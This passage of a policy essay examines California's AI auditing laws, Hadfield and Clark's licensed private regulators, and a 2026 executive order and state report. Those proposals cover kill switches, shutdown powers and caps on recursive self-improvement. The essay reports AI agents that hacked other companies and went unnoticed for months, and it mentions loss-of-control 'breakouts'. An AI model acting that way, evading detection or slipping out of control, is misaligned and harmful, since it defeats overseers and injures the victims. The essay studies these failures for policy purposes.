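In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, which claimants could have rebutted with evidence. A redraft in January 2026 gave the attorney general's role to a new state commission. It also dropped the presumption, as the bill's successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

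The June 2026 draft would have had the commission write two sets of standards for auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). One would have covered minimum compliance with state law, and the other would have rewarded systems substantially safer than the law required. The legislature removed the commission and its standards before the Senate gave final approval, 37 to 0.

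No liability shield survived in the enacted law, which provides only that an audit carried out to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A court could probably have considered such an audit without this provision. The audit might even help the claimant if it identified a danger that the developer then ignored.

Dropping the shield kept lawsuits as a deterrent but gave developers less reason to volunteer for an assessment. The Senate committee thought that gaining the trust of customers and government buyers might be incentive enough. That is plausible for a company selling to hospitals, but a developer that expects its model to do badly would have little reason to take part.

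### Hadfield's licensed private regulators

California's model draws on the work of Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who studies law and AI. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private companies to act as regulators. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and every AI developer would have to hire a licensed regulator of its choice. The private regulators would write the detailed rules and inspect their clients. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

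The proposal addresses the main weakness of ordinary licensing, which is that officials know less than the developers they supervise. A private regulator could pay enough to hire specialists and could change a test in weeks without waiting for a legislature. Competition would also give it a reason to find cheaper ways to make models safe.

Competition could equally make regulators lax, as the Senate committee feared of SB 813's certifiers. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results. That should work for self-driving cars, because crashes are common enough to count. Catastrophes are too rare. Suppose the government allows each developer a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator lets all six of its clients run a 1% chance. The probability that nothing goes wrong in five years is still about 74%:

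0.99^30 ≈ 0.74

The government would therefore have to judge the regulator by its methods and its clients' near misses. That requires good incident reports and much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

SB 813 adopts only part of the idea. The state approves private assessors but doesn't set results for them to achieve or require developers to hire them.

### The September order

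Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, sometimes without anyone noticing for months. The order brought forward the deadline for SB 813's application rules and criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the deadline for AB 1405's registry from January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, because the statute sets that date.

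The order also told the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and report by 16 November on whether certain changes to the law would be feasible and effective. They included:

- placing verification organizations inside large developers' labs to carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
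- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organization would check on an ongoing basis;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control events.

LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

### What the November report recommends

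The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on it. The report's proposals are recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass new laws to impose most of them on developers. The table is based on the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

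| Recommendation | When it acts | Compared with SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| State sets baseline standards for all AI developers | Before harm | Goes further: SB 1047 let developers write their own protocols and covered only the most expensive models |
| Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment | Mostly before harm | Goes further: under SB 1047 developers tested their own models, and auditors checked compliance |
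| Wider incident reporting | After an event, possibly before anyone is hurt | Similar: SB 1047 already covered near misses |
| Verified containment plans, and state power to order an immediate shutdown | Plans before harm; orders in an emergency | Goes further: SB 1047 required the means to shut down, but the state had to ask a court to act |
| Power to cap AI that designs its successors | Before harm | Goes further: SB 1047 had no specific limit |

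State-written standards would be the largest change from SB 53. They would also address Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models. But applying the standards to every developer would increase the risk that regulation protects large companies from competition, because a start-up with ten employees could face the same rules as OpenAI. The state could reduce this risk by varying the tests with a model's capabilities.

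Whether mandatory testing amounts to licensing depends on whether a model that fails can still be released. In a June essay that the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the largest ones for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and releases to be "blocked or reversed" if models did not meet high safety standards. The governor's summary recommends testing but does not mention a ban on releasing models that fail. A California law that required tests without such a ban would in that respect be weaker than SB 1047, which would have prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk.

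An emergency shutdown order would be much faster than the court injunction that SB 1047 relied on. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed that a company can switch off a closed model quickly, but also that an order without clear criteria leads to months of argument. If a three-day shutdown would cost a developer and its customers $300 million, ordering one to prevent a $10 billion disaster would be worthwhile when the chance of disaster was above 3%. Officials would have to estimate that chance within hours. They would also need to discover the problem in time, which is hard if agents can go undetected for months.

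The proposed cap concerns recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. If this definition is taken literally, a company could easily avoid the cap by having an engineer approve each design. A workable cap might limit the computing power that AI-run research can use, or require outside tests before each new generation of models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the report included a ban on recursive self-improvement, whereas the governor's office describes a power to cap it. This is probably the most important recommendation for someone who holds the single-try view, because a rapid series of more capable models could leave no time to learn from the first failure.

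Safety advocates praised the report, and some wanted faster action. AVERI, a non-profit that works on frontier AI audits, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). That article draws on the governor's press releases, so it includes no critics.

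Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office and said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". He called the panel's work a starting point, which leaves him free to drop or weaken any part of it.

### Evidence at work, or two lost years

The events of 2026 can look like a success for the transparency approach, because serious incidents persuaded people whom predictions had not. Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as a modest law that legislators could learn from, and Newsom published plans for mandatory standards less than 14 months after signing it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both auditing laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

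Incidents did lead to stricter proposals, as the supporters of transparency who designed SB 53 had hoped. But the law supplied little of the evidence, because the breakouts became public without its incident reports.

Critics of the veto can reply that California's 2024 bill already included audits, near-miss reports and shutdown requirements. Most of its duties would have applied from January 2025. If Becerra signed a law in 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028, three years after that date. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the Guardian that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

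The case that California lost time is strongest for near-miss reporting and auditing. The state could have required both without first knowing the right safety standard, and SB 1047's yearly audits would have given auditors two more years of practice. The case is weaker for the technical standards. SB 1047 did not specify how to isolate a hacking test or limit AI-run research, and a state standard written in 2024 might well have left out both, whereas officials now have real failures to study.

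How much the delay mattered also depends on how AI will fail. On the many-try view, California learned from an attack that injured nobody and can now write better rules. The state was lucky that the failure was survivable, on the single-try view, and will keep relying on luck until new rules take effect.
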